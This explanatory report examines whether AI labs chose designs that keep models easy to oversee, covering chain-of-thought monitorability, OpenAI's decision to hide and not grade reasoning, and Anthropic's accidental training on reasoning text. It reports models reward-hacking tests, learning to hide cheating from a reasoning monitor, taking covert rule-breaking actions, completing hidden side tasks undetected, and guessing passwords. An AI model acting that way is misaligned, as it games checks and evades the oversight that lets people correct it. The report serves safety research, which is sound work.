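# Whether safety-focused AI labs have chosen architectures and training methods to make their models easier to align

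## What it would mean to choose a design for alignability

Alignability is how easy a kind of AI system is to align with human intentions, to understand and to oversee. It describes a type of design, whereas alignment describes how well a particular model behaves. A model can behave well for reasons nobody understands, or behave badly but have faults that are easy to find and fix. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, determine much of a model's alignability early, when they decide how to structure the network and what to reward in training. They mostly make those decisions to get a more capable or cheaper model. Several leading companies also say that safety shapes how they build, which raises the question of whether any of them has chosen a design because it would be easier to align.

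The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wanted to help future developers "select for AGI designs that are alignment-conducive", according to *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a note on the institute's 2017 fundraiser. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) A later forum discussion, *Which possible AI systems are relatively safe*, starts from the presumption that some architectures and methods are "more alignable than others" when capabilities are held constant. This condition matters because a weak model is nearly always easier to oversee than a strong one. In what they presented as quick lists, contributors suggested that a system is safer if its reasoning appears in natural language, if it has no hidden states, and if it splits tasks into parts that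 people can follow.

Which labs count as safety-focused depends on how they described themselves when they were founded. OpenAI's December 2015 announcement said its goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, and its 2018 charter added a commitment to the research needed to make AGI safe. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, introduced itself as an AI safety and research company. Safe Superintelligence, a much smaller lab founded in 2024, named a safe superintelligence as its only product. Google DeepMind is a less clear case because DeepMind's founders described their mission as solving intelligence. It counts as safety-focused more because of its long-running safety research and later policies. Founding statements are easy to write, so they can only establish which labs' choices are worth examining.

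### Why hard problems end up in the chain of thought

Nearly every leading language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a feed-forward step reworks each list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the stack again to get the next.

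The developer fixes the network's depth, which is its number of layers, before training starts. One pass through the layers can do a lot of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence, because each layer builds on what the layers beneath it have produced. This limit affects some problems more than others. For example, if a ball is under one of five cups and the cups are shuffled, working out where it ends up takes more sequential steps the longer the shuffling goes on, but the number of layers stays the same.

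A model can get round the limit by writing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information in a transformer can move up to a higher layer or across to a later token, but never down to a lower layer. A result computed near the top can therefore return to the bottom only as a token that the model writes and then reads in on its next pass. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working of a maths problem. The model does the first part, notes the intermediate result, and uses the note as input for the next part. These notes make up the chain of thought (CoT), the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts.

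There is a mathematical version of the argument. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, considered transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. They proved that without a CoT such a network can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input (the circuits may grow wider, within limits). With a CoT the picture changes:

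SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

The left side is the set of all problems that a circuit with about T(n) gates can solve on inputs of length n. The right side is the set that a transformer can solve if it may write T(n) steps, with constant precision and internal lists whose length grows only as the logarithm of n. In the proof, the transformer computes one gate per step and writes down the gate's output. The next step can then read that output as if it were part of the input, so the depth count restarts at zero.

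Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks, including a version of the cup problem in which the model has to combine a series of permutations of five items. Without a CoT, accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, the same as guessing among five. With the partial results written out, the models solved the task. To test whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers ran a third condition in which they used the partial results as extra training labels but never fed them back into the model as text. On the tasks that resist parallel computation, the models with a CoT still did better, by a wide margin when the networks were shallow.

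*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain of thought adds little if its length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input's length. For an input of a thousand tokens, that is roughly the difference between ten steps and a thousand.

These theorems concern what a network could compute with ideal weights, and the experiments used toy models. Larger models show the same effect less clearly. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, in which a six-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent when researchers trained it to answer without intermediate steps.

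The limit is lucky for anyone who wants to oversee a model, because the reasoning that hard tasks require has to pass through text that people can read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost every setting tested, a monitor that read the CoT did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Such tests measure what is usually called monitorability, which is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its CoT and its actions. Monitorability is only one part of alignability, but it is the part that researchers have found ways to score.

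The luck has limits. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write down its reasoning from tasks on which it only tends to. A harmful act that takes little thought might leave no trace in the text. The argument about depth also doesn't guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean. Models write readable English mainly because they learned from human writing, and later training could make their text less readable.

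The amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down also changes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues from wider evidence that the link with text prediction is strong. So ordinary progress reduces some of the advantage of readable reasoning, even if nobody intends it to. Changes of architecture can reduce it faster. For instance, a looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. This increases what Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, call opaque serial depth, the longest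 chain of computing steps that avoids readable text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses looping to a limited extent.

### What the grader rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a vast body of mostly human writing, a stage called pretraining. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring sequences of tokens more likely. The grader may be a program, such as a set of tests for code, or another model that judges the work. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI became confident in scaling up this kind of training in mid-2023, when an internal project showed that pretrained models could learn to form their own chains of thought.

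In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the grader scores only the final result, so the CoT is under no pressure except to be useful. OpenAI likens it to a private space where the model can think what it likes without punishment, which is why a monitor might find plain statements of bad intent there. But the reward also does nothing to keep the text legible, and Korbak and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models drifted away from readable English under outcome rewards.

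Process supervision rewards each step of the reasoning. It might teach a model to reason more safely, and it can be used to supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. But it is a form of optimisation pressure on the CoT, meaning any training signal that rewards or penalises what the CoT says. Suppose a coding model writes that it will fake a result because the tests check only three inputs, and the grader marks it down for the remark. The model can avoid the penalty either by writing honest code or by faking the result and leaving out the remark. A grader that looks only for the remark will give both the same score.

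Developers can also put pressure on the CoT indirectly. Because the same weights produce the CoT and the final answer, training the answers to look good may also make the reasoning look good. Length limits encourage a model to write down less of its reasoning. If developers use a CoT monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks, then over many training runs they may favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.

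Still, pressure on the CoT need not do harm. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for chains of thought that carry more information about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried it on, whose CoTs had become harder to monitor. The result is early, but it makes a blanket rule against putting pressure on the CoT harder to defend. Such pressure also complicates the idea of alignability, because two features meant to make a model easier to align can conflict. The lists in *Which possible AI systems are relatively safe* include both reasoning that is openly and faithfully expressed and training that is "process-based", but a lab that rewards the reasoning steps risks making the reasoning less open.

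### Telling a design choice from a safeguard

A model's architecture is the structure of its network: its layers, how information flows between them, and what passes from one step to the next. Its training method determines what it learns from and what it gets rewarded for. Developers also add safeguards to finished models, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. These may do a lot of good, but they fall outside the subject because a company can switch them on or off without changing the model. A program that monitors a finished model's CoT and raises an alarm is also a safeguard, but keeping that program's output out of the grader used in training is a choice of training method, because it changes what the model learns.

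A design that makes a model easier to oversee may have come about for other reasons. For example, the speaker in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* calls the transformer's limit on serial processing "serendipitous", so nobody deserves credit for foreseeing that it would help with oversight. Five questions help to tell a deliberate choice from a lucky one.

1. Was a real alternative available? A lab that did what everyone else was doing, with no workable substitute in sight, has not chosen much.
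2. Did the lab give alignability as a reason at the time? An explanation that first appears years later, when safety has become good publicity, deserves less weight.
3. Did the lab give up capability, money or speed? OpenAI uses the term monitorability tax for a cost of this kind. Its researchers found that a smaller model which reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one and be easier to monitor, at the price of more computing and slightly lower scores.
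4. Did the choice last under competition? A lab can easily keep to a costly design while it leads the field.
5. Can an outsider check it? Companies seldom publish the architecture or the reward of their best models, and readable text on a screen does not prove that all the reasoning went through it.

An invented company, Larkfield, shows how the answers can differ. In March it has two versions of its next reasoning model. One writes its reasoning as text. The other passes lists of internal numbers from step to step, scores the same on Larkfield's tests and costs 30 per cent less to run. Larkfield releases the text version and says in its launch post that staff want to be able to read the reasoning. A year later a rival halves its prices, and Larkfield releases a successor with a much less detailed document that does not mention how the model reasons.

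Larkfield had a real alternative, since it had built one. It gave its reason at the time, and by its own account it paid more for the design it chose. Whether it kept that design during the price war is unknown, and its silence is a bad sign but not proof. Larkfield fails on the last question. Nobody outside the company has seen the cheaper version, so the 30 per cent figure also rests on Larkfield's word, and customers who see tidy English from the new model cannot tell what else passes between its steps. If the text version had been cheaper from the start, the same launch post would have told an observer almost nothing about why Larkfield chose it.

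## OpenAI's decision to hide and not grade its models' reasoning

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Older chat models could work through a problem in writing if asked, but the o1 models learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering, which made them much better at hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for the strongest American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average and the full version of o1 solved 74 per cent. OpenAI decided not to train the chain of thought to follow the same rules as the model's answers, and not to let users read it.

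### What OpenAI wrote at the time

OpenAI explained the decision in its launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It thought the chain of thought (CoT) could be used to monitor the model, if the text was legible and reflected what the model was really doing. For example, OpenAI might later want to check the CoT for signs that the model was manipulating a user. OpenAI said that for this to work the model needed "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", so the company could not train the CoT to comply with its policies or to please users. Without that training, the CoT might contain things OpenAI would not allow in an answer, and the company did not want users to see it.

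OpenAI then said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage, and "the option to pursue" CoT monitoring in deciding to hide the text, but it did not rank them. It admitted that hiding the CoT had disadvantages and tried to make up for some of them by training o1 to repeat useful ideas from the CoT in its answers. Users also got a model-written summary of the reasoning. The launch post did include the raw CoTs for several sample problems.

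OpenAI did not say what it meant by competitive advantage, but readers quickly guessed that it wanted to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. If the CoT were public, rivals could use it this way to get cheaply what OpenAI had paid a great deal to produce. On the day of the release, the programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, named safety and competition as the two key reasons for hiding the CoT. Some other readers suspected that the talk of monitoring was mostly a pretext. About a week later, Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024) reported that users who asked o1 about its hidden reasoning risked a ban from ChatGPT. Fear of copying explains such bans more easily than the need to monitor the model does, although the bans also kept unfiltered text from the public.

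It is fair to suspect that OpenAI hid the chain of thought (CoT) to stop rivals from copying it, but that motive doesn't explain why OpenAI refused to train the CoT to follow its policies. A company worried only about copying could hide the CoT and still grade it, because grading doesn't affect what rivals can see. The refusal to grade is therefore better evidence of a safety motive than the hiding is. It isn't conclusive, since rewarding only results is also simpler than judging long reasoning.

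### Why an ungraded chain of thought might stay informative

When the grader checks only the result, a coding model that gets round a test receives the same reward whether or not its reasoning mentions the plan, so training does not favour leaving the plan out.

Candour may even have a small advantage. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, point out that a language model chooses each word in the light of what it has already written. If its CoT contains a remark about skipping the tests, then

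p(hack | CoT) > p(genuine fix | CoT)

Here p is a probability and the bar means "given", so once the model has written down a plan to cheat, it is more likely to cheat than to solve the task properly. If the cheating succeeds, training reinforces the whole sequence, including the plan.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also argues that because much of a reasoning model's ability comes from its CoT, a monitor that reads the CoT can follow "exactly the capability increase from reasoning". In an April 2026 podcast interview, which appears in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he compared this to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers. Those numbers might reveal something because nobody trains them to look innocent. The CoT should be treated the same way, and it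 has the great advantage of being in English.

The argument shows only that outcome rewards give a model no direct incentive to hide anything. Indirect pressures remain, and Pachocki accepts that a model may also misbehave without using its CoT. In its December 2025 evaluations, OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, but monitorability was very low on a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The evaluations also covered two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose early in training and did not fall much afterwards, as the argument predicts, though two runs are a small sample.

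### Pachocki's account of the motive

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had deliberately designed o1-preview to hide its chain of thought, "to protect it from supervision pressure in the long term". In a footnote, he said that preventing distillation was a secondary reason and that monitorability had been the bigger priority throughout development.

Pachocki's account reverses the reasoning in the 2024 launch post, where OpenAI wanted to hide the CoT because it had not trained it. In his account, OpenAI hid the CoT so that nobody would have to train it later. He had argued in the April interview that ChatGPT has to be helpful and harmless in everything it shows users, so if the product displayed the CoT, OpenAI would eventually have to train that to be helpful and harmless too. OpenAI had made much the same case in an October 2025 livestream. According to a viewer's transcript,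 *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, the speaker said that a fully visible CoT would become part of the overall experience and would then be very difficult to keep out of supervision.

ChatGPT shows users summaries of the CoT instead, which reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Baker and colleagues note that users who read a summary before choosing between two responses may be judging the reasoning as well as the answer. If OpenAI trains on those preferences, it indirectly puts some pressure on the CoT.

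The launch post contains about half of Pachocki's argument. In it, OpenAI says that monitoring requires an untrained CoT and that it would not show users an untrained one, but not that showing the CoT would lead to training it. OpenAI also says only that it "may wish" to monitor the CoT in the future, which is weak language for a main motive. The missing step was in print by March 2025, when Baker and colleagues put showing CoTs to users first in their list of incentives that might lead developers to put training pressure on the CoT. Pachocki therefore did not invent the argument in 2026, but the 2024 documents can't confirm his ranking of the reasons.

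Pachocki's two accounts of the motive differ. In April he said that protecting the chain of thought was the primary motivation "for me", and that there had been some internal discussion. Distillation had not occurred to him at first, but he called it "a big factor as well". In September he described protecting the chain of thought as the priority for "us" and put distillation in a footnote. Both accounts could be true, since Pachocki, the chief scientist, may have cared mainly about monitoring while some of his colleagues cared mainly about distillation by rivals. Safety was probably a real reason from the start, and the commercial benefit probably made the decision much easier to agree on. The only evidence for anything more exact is Pachocki's word, given two years after the event, and he has an interest in the answer.

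### What happened when researchers penalised the reasoning

OpenAI decided to hide and not grade its models' reasoning before it had published any experiment supporting that decision. Baker and colleagues, an OpenAI team that included Pachocki, published the evidence six months later.

The researchers first monitored a new reasoning model, then OpenAI's most capable, while it trained on coding tasks. The model earned its reward when a project's tests all passed. During training it discovered two ways to pass them without doing the work, and both spread to nearly every task. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to look for cheating, without training it specially to do so. GPT-4o caught 60 per cent of these cheats when it saw only the model's actions and final outputs, and 95 per cent when it could also read the CoT. For one of the two cheats, the rate rose from 40 to 93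 per cent. GPT-4o's flags were almost as reliable with the CoT as without it. Of the cases it flagged, 77 per cent were known cheats when it had the CoT and 81 per cent when it did not, and some of the rest may have been other kinds of cheating.

A developer with a monitor that good at spotting plans to cheat might want to penalize the model for those plans. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model. They built tasks in which the model could alter the tests, although they had instructed it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the altered tests but failed the original ones. They rewarded one version of the model just for passing, and the other only if it passed without setting off a GPT-4o monitor that read its chain of thought.

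The version without the penalty cheated more and more as training went on, but it did so openly, and by halfway through training the monitor caught nearly every case. The penalised version solved more tasks properly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

Early in training, the penalty had produced more genuine solutions and no more cheating than before. But it is hard to know when to stop, and the researchers could see when things went wrong only because they had a separate way of detecting altered tests. A company that trains a model on thousands of different kinds of work will often have no such check.

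Leaving the CoT ungraded has drawbacks too. Baker and colleagues used the monitor to filter finished attempts, letting the model try up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Halfway through training, the version without the penalty often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 tries. Leaving the CoT ungraded had not made that model behave better, but it had let the researchers see the cheating, so they could repair the tasks that rewarded it. OpenAI made such repairs when training its more advanced model, and the two widespread cheats soon declined.

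The experiment was limited because the cheating was simple and the monitor in the penalty test could not see the model's actions, which made it easier to fool than one a company would actually use. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought until they understood it better, and that they treat even light pressure with "extreme caution". This is softer than the launch post, where OpenAI had said it could not train *any* policy compliance onto the chain of thought.

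### The monitorability tax

Baker and colleagues warned that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax". OpenAI tried to measure this tax in its December 2025 study *Monitoring Monitorability*.

The researchers trained a family of models of different sizes, the largest using about a hundred times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. They then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. Every model was run at several levels of reasoning effort, which produced shorter or longer CoTs, and its capability was measured by its average score on three standard tests. To measure monitorability, the researchers used 13 evaluations and a score called g-mean². This is the share of cases needing a flag that a monitor flags, multiplied by the share of the other cases that it clears. A monitor that gets 90 per cent of the first group right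 and 80 per cent of the second scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

This comparison showed that a smaller model that reasons for longer can replace a larger one. A company could instead spend the extra computing on letting the larger model reason for longer, but OpenAI found that the smaller model would be easier to monitor and only slightly less capable. The smaller model is probably easier to monitor because it does less computation for each token, so it has to write down more of its thinking.

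These results are a first estimate. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. OpenAI also tested capability on the same kinds of tasks the models had trained on, so the tradeoff might be worse on other tasks. It did not count the time users would spend waiting for a longer CoT, which could matter a good deal to a company selling a chatbot.

OpenAI has not said that it pays this tax. In the December 2025 study, OpenAI wrote only that as models improve "it may become necessary to pay such a tax" to release them safely, and it did not name a product that it had made smaller for this reason. Nine months later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring was "progressively diminishing", partly because better pretraining lets models do more without written reasoning. A smaller model that writes more would help in that situation.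 Pachocki hoped for research on how different training objectives interact and for monitors that can also read a network's internal numbers, but he did not mention choosing smaller models.

### Deliberative alignment, a partial exception

The launch post also contains a claim that seems to contradict the rule. In the safety section, OpenAI reported that "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" was an effective way to teach a model human values. A few paragraphs later, it said that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought. The apparent contradiction puzzled some readers.

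The explanation probably lies in a method that OpenAI described three months later in *Deliberative alignment* (2024) and said it had used on its o-series models. In the first of the method's two stages, a reasoning model receives a request that raises a safety question, along with the relevant policy and an instruction to consult it. The model writes a CoT that refers to the policy, and then an answer. A separate judge model discards the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to reproduce both the CoT and the answer, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it without seeing it.

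The second stage is reinforcement learning. BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment* explains that a judge model scores the responses against the safety policy, and the scores serve as the reward. The judge does not see the chain of thought. OpenAI therefore shapes the reasoning by imitation in the first stage but does not grade it in the second.

Whether deliberative alignment breaks the 2024 rule depends on the rule's purpose. If OpenAI meant never to train the policy-related content of the CoT, the method clearly breaks the rule, because its first stage trains the model on the wording of its reasoning. But if the aim was to avoid punishing a model for revealing its thoughts, the method mostly complies. In the first stage the model imitates a fixed set of examples, without the trial and error through which the penalised model in the experiment learned to evade its monitor.

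Imitation could still do some damage, because a model that has learned from thousands of CoTs in which the writer consults the policy might keep writing such passages out of habit, even when they have little to do with its answer. Baker and colleagues raised a similar worry about their own company's method. They had no evidence either way, but suggested that the imitation stage might introduce CoTs that are harder to monitor, and that later reinforcement learning might then strengthen them.

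The benefits are easier to see. On a set of difficult requests designed to draw out harmful answers, o1-preview responded safely 93 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 71 per cent, though the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI later used deliberative alignment to discourage covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that the rate of these actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in a version of o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in a version of o4-mini. The company warned that the models might have behaved better because they recognised the tests, and that its results depended on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. The training may have made that reasoning less trustworthy, because it taught the models to discuss the rules against scheming there.

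### The five questions

OpenAI could have shown users the full CoT, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking. It could also have graded the reasoning, since its own researchers had already worked on rewarding individual steps.

On the day of the release, OpenAI said that one reason for hiding and not grading the reasoning was to make its models easier to align. It had little to gain from saying so, and no published experiment yet supported this reason. This early statement is the strongest evidence that alignment influenced the decision, even though the claim that monitoring mattered most came later.

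How much OpenAI gave up is harder to judge. By not penalising bad reasoning, it gave up the early improvement that Baker and colleagues saw in their experiment, and nobody outside the company knows how large that improvement would be in a commercial model. Hiding the CoT made the product less informative for users but also protected OpenAI from being copied, so on balance it may not have hurt the company.

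The rule was still company policy two years and several generations of models later. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had "strived to maintain" it, and doing so has been difficult. Reasoning models now talk to people and to other AIs while they work, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, so private reasoning has become harder to separate from public output. Graders also accidentally had access to the CoT in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Still, OpenAI would have had little reason to look for such mistakes or publish them if it did not take the rule seriously.

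Outsiders can check very little of this. OpenAI does not publish its reward systems, and ChatGPT's users see a summary instead of the CoT. They could not tell from the summary whether OpenAI had trained the CoT to look good.

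## Anthropic's changing policy on training the reasoning text

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with an "extended thinking" mode, and let users read the raw chain of thought (CoT), the kind of text that OpenAI was hiding. By the end of that year Anthropic had a rule against training on the CoT. In 2026 it discovered more than once that its software had been training on the CoT despite the rule.

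### From a visible chain of thought to a stated rule

In its launch post, *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic said that a visible CoT would help users check Claude's answers. It could also help with alignment, because researchers had already looked for deception by comparing a model's reasoning with its outputs. Anthropic warned that the thinking would sound more detached than Claude's usual answers because it had not applied its standard character training, which shapes Claude's personality, to the thought process. It wanted Claude to have "maximum leeway" to think whatever it needed to reach the answer.

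This resembles OpenAI's decision of five months earlier, though OpenAI said it left the CoT alone so that it could monitor it, while Anthropic's stated reason was mainly about solving problems. Leaving out character training also does not necessarily keep the CoT away from every grader. Anthropic came closer to OpenAI's argument in a passage it called much more speculative, which said that models might start to think less predictably or hide some of their thoughts if they learned during training that those thoughts would be on display. Anthropic said it would reconsider showing the CoT in later models, and with Claude 4, three months later, it began to summarise longer CoTs.

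Anthropic also doubted from the start that monitoring the CoT could support strong arguments about a model's safety, because its research suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they never mention in their thinking. This doubt gave Anthropic less reason to protect the CoT.

Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model includes the company's first detailed alignment assessment, which covers many possible kinds of misalignment. During training, the systems that judged Opus 4's behaviour could see its chains of thought (CoTs), according to a pilot risk report in which Anthropic (2025) reviewed the model's risks as of that summer. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and saw the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT,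 demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote that this exposure seemed to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid training on the CoT.

Anthropic's next system cards were inconsistent. The one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a section on whether the model's reasoning was faithful, but did not say whether Anthropic had trained on it. Outside researchers complained that such a gap in a very thorough document was a bad sign. In October 2025, Anthropic clarified its practice for Sonnet 4.5 in the card for a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. The card for Opus 4.5 omitted the subject again until 5 December, when Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph confirming that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". The omission was probably an oversight, but for a week or two outsiders could not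 tell whether it was.

Anthropic stated the rule and its purpose more clearly in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model it had released only to selected customers. It said that it does not train models against any monitor that reads their CoT or internal numbers, because a monitor used that way would stop being a useful measure.

Anthropic listed two exceptions, one of which was an accident. The other concerned supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Some of the examples came from earlier models' transcripts and were selected partly by filters that could read the CoT.

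### How the graders came to see the reasoning

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed an earlier, smaller accident in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A technical error had exposed some chains of thought to the training signal, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research puts the share at less than 0.01 per cent of samples.

The larger error gave the code that calculated rewards access to the CoT in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science, technology, engineering and maths. Anthropic said the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but did not give a share for either. The error was therefore already present, and unnoticed, in the model whose smaller leak Anthropic had just reported.

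It was also present in Opus 4.7, where it affected 7.8 per cent of episodes, and to a much smaller extent in Opus 4.8. In August 2026 Anthropic published new estimates in a longer risk report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes them:

| Model | Earlier figure | August 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | affected, no share given | 0.2% |
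| Mythos Preview | about 8% | 5.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | much less than Opus 4.7 | 0.27% |

For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a model that Anthropic released in June, the August estimate was 2.7 per cent.

The columns may count different things, since the earlier figures are for episodes that the error affected and the August ones are for leaked episodes that Anthropic actually trained on. A lab may discard some episodes before it updates the model, which could explain part of the difference. The August figures may also be too low. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic described the 2.7 per cent as a lower bound and aimed to bring leakage below 0.1 per cent with new controls. It admitted that it had previously thought almost all the leaks were fixed, "only to discover additional sources of CoT leakage in further analysis".

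### Did the leaks change the models?

In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing things down. There was a small warning sign in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Earlier models almost never succeeded when they wrote long CoTs, while Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of such runs.

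By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic held the firmer view that the leaks had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, though it saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. It is hard to establish from one model that the leaks caused the damage, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessor, and a more capable model might be better at concealing information even without the leaks.

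The later models don't settle the matter. Opus 4.8 had far less exposure than Opus 4.7, but the reduction had no significant effect on its success in SHADE-Arena or on a separate set of monitorability tests. Opus 4.8 was also worse than other recent Claude models at controlling what it wrote in its CoT when told to, which is good for monitoring. Mythos 5.1, which followed in September 2026, was better at this than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 treats this as "weak evidence" that its CoT has become harder to monitor. If the leaks were the main cause of these changes, models with more exposure should be consistently harder to monitor, but they are not.

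A commenter on the forum copy of Redwood's article doubted that the accident had put any pressure on the CoT. If a task asks a model to fill in a spreadsheet, the commenter argued, the reward code checks the spreadsheet, and it makes no difference whether the code could also have read the CoT. On this view, Anthropic had been sloppy but had not trained on the CoT in any way that mattered.

The reply in the same discussion was that a reward does not always come from a simple check. It may come from another model with a list of things to look for, which could well include parts of the developer's general rules for good behaviour. Even a model that judges only whether the task is complete might give an attempt a lower score after reading a plan to cheat in its reasoning. Anthropic's account supports this reply. In some cases, the code that received the CoTs included preference models (models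 that score responses by how good they seem), and Anthropic accepted that this "would have applied some supervision to chains-of-thought". The commenter may still be right about many of the episodes, but Anthropic has not said how many.

Computer-use tasks, one of the three affected kinds, also give a model many chances to write something incriminating. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some of these tasks rewarded models for guessing passwords at login screens. About half of its computer-use environments either encouraged cheating or made it possible. Anthropic found this in a later training run, so it is only weak evidence of what happened to Mythos Preview.

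The error can also affect later models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the earliest models in this chain had been under some pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of. Mythos Preview could pass on a habit of leaving things out to its successors in the same way, even if nobody ever exposed another CoT to a grader.

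Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that the accidents are not the main problem. He guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Claude does not clearly separate thinking from answering. Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer, which Anthropic does grade, so what it learns about how an answer should look may carry over to the CoT. If this is right, Anthropic's training could put considerable pressure on the reasoning even if the company prevented every accident.

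### Redwood's case that the error was cheap to prevent

Redwood's complaint was mainly about process. It speculated that many groups at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel, that any group could expose the CoT by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the environments. It estimated that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably before training would have taken "a couple person-weeks".

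Redwood Research suggested reading a random sample of 100 inputs to the reward code. If 8 per cent of them contain a CoT that should not be there, the chance of missing the error is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,000. For Mythos Preview, then, the check would almost certainly have worked, provided the person doing it knew what to look for. It works much less well for rare errors. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a sample of 100 would miss the problem 99 times out of 100, and Redwood accepted that the small leak in Opus 4.6 would have been harder to find this way. The August estimate for Opus 4.6 creates a further difficulty. If the share of exposed episodes was anywhere near 0.2 per cent, the same check would have missed it about 82 per cent of the time.

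Redwood's other test depends less on luck. An engineer changes only the CoT in a finished attempt and runs the reward code again. If the score changes by more than random variation would explain, the grader is reading the CoT. The test can run automatically in every environment. One commenter added that software companies routinely run automatic tests of this kind before deploying anything, and guessed that Anthropic's safety and infrastructure staff had not been talking to each other.

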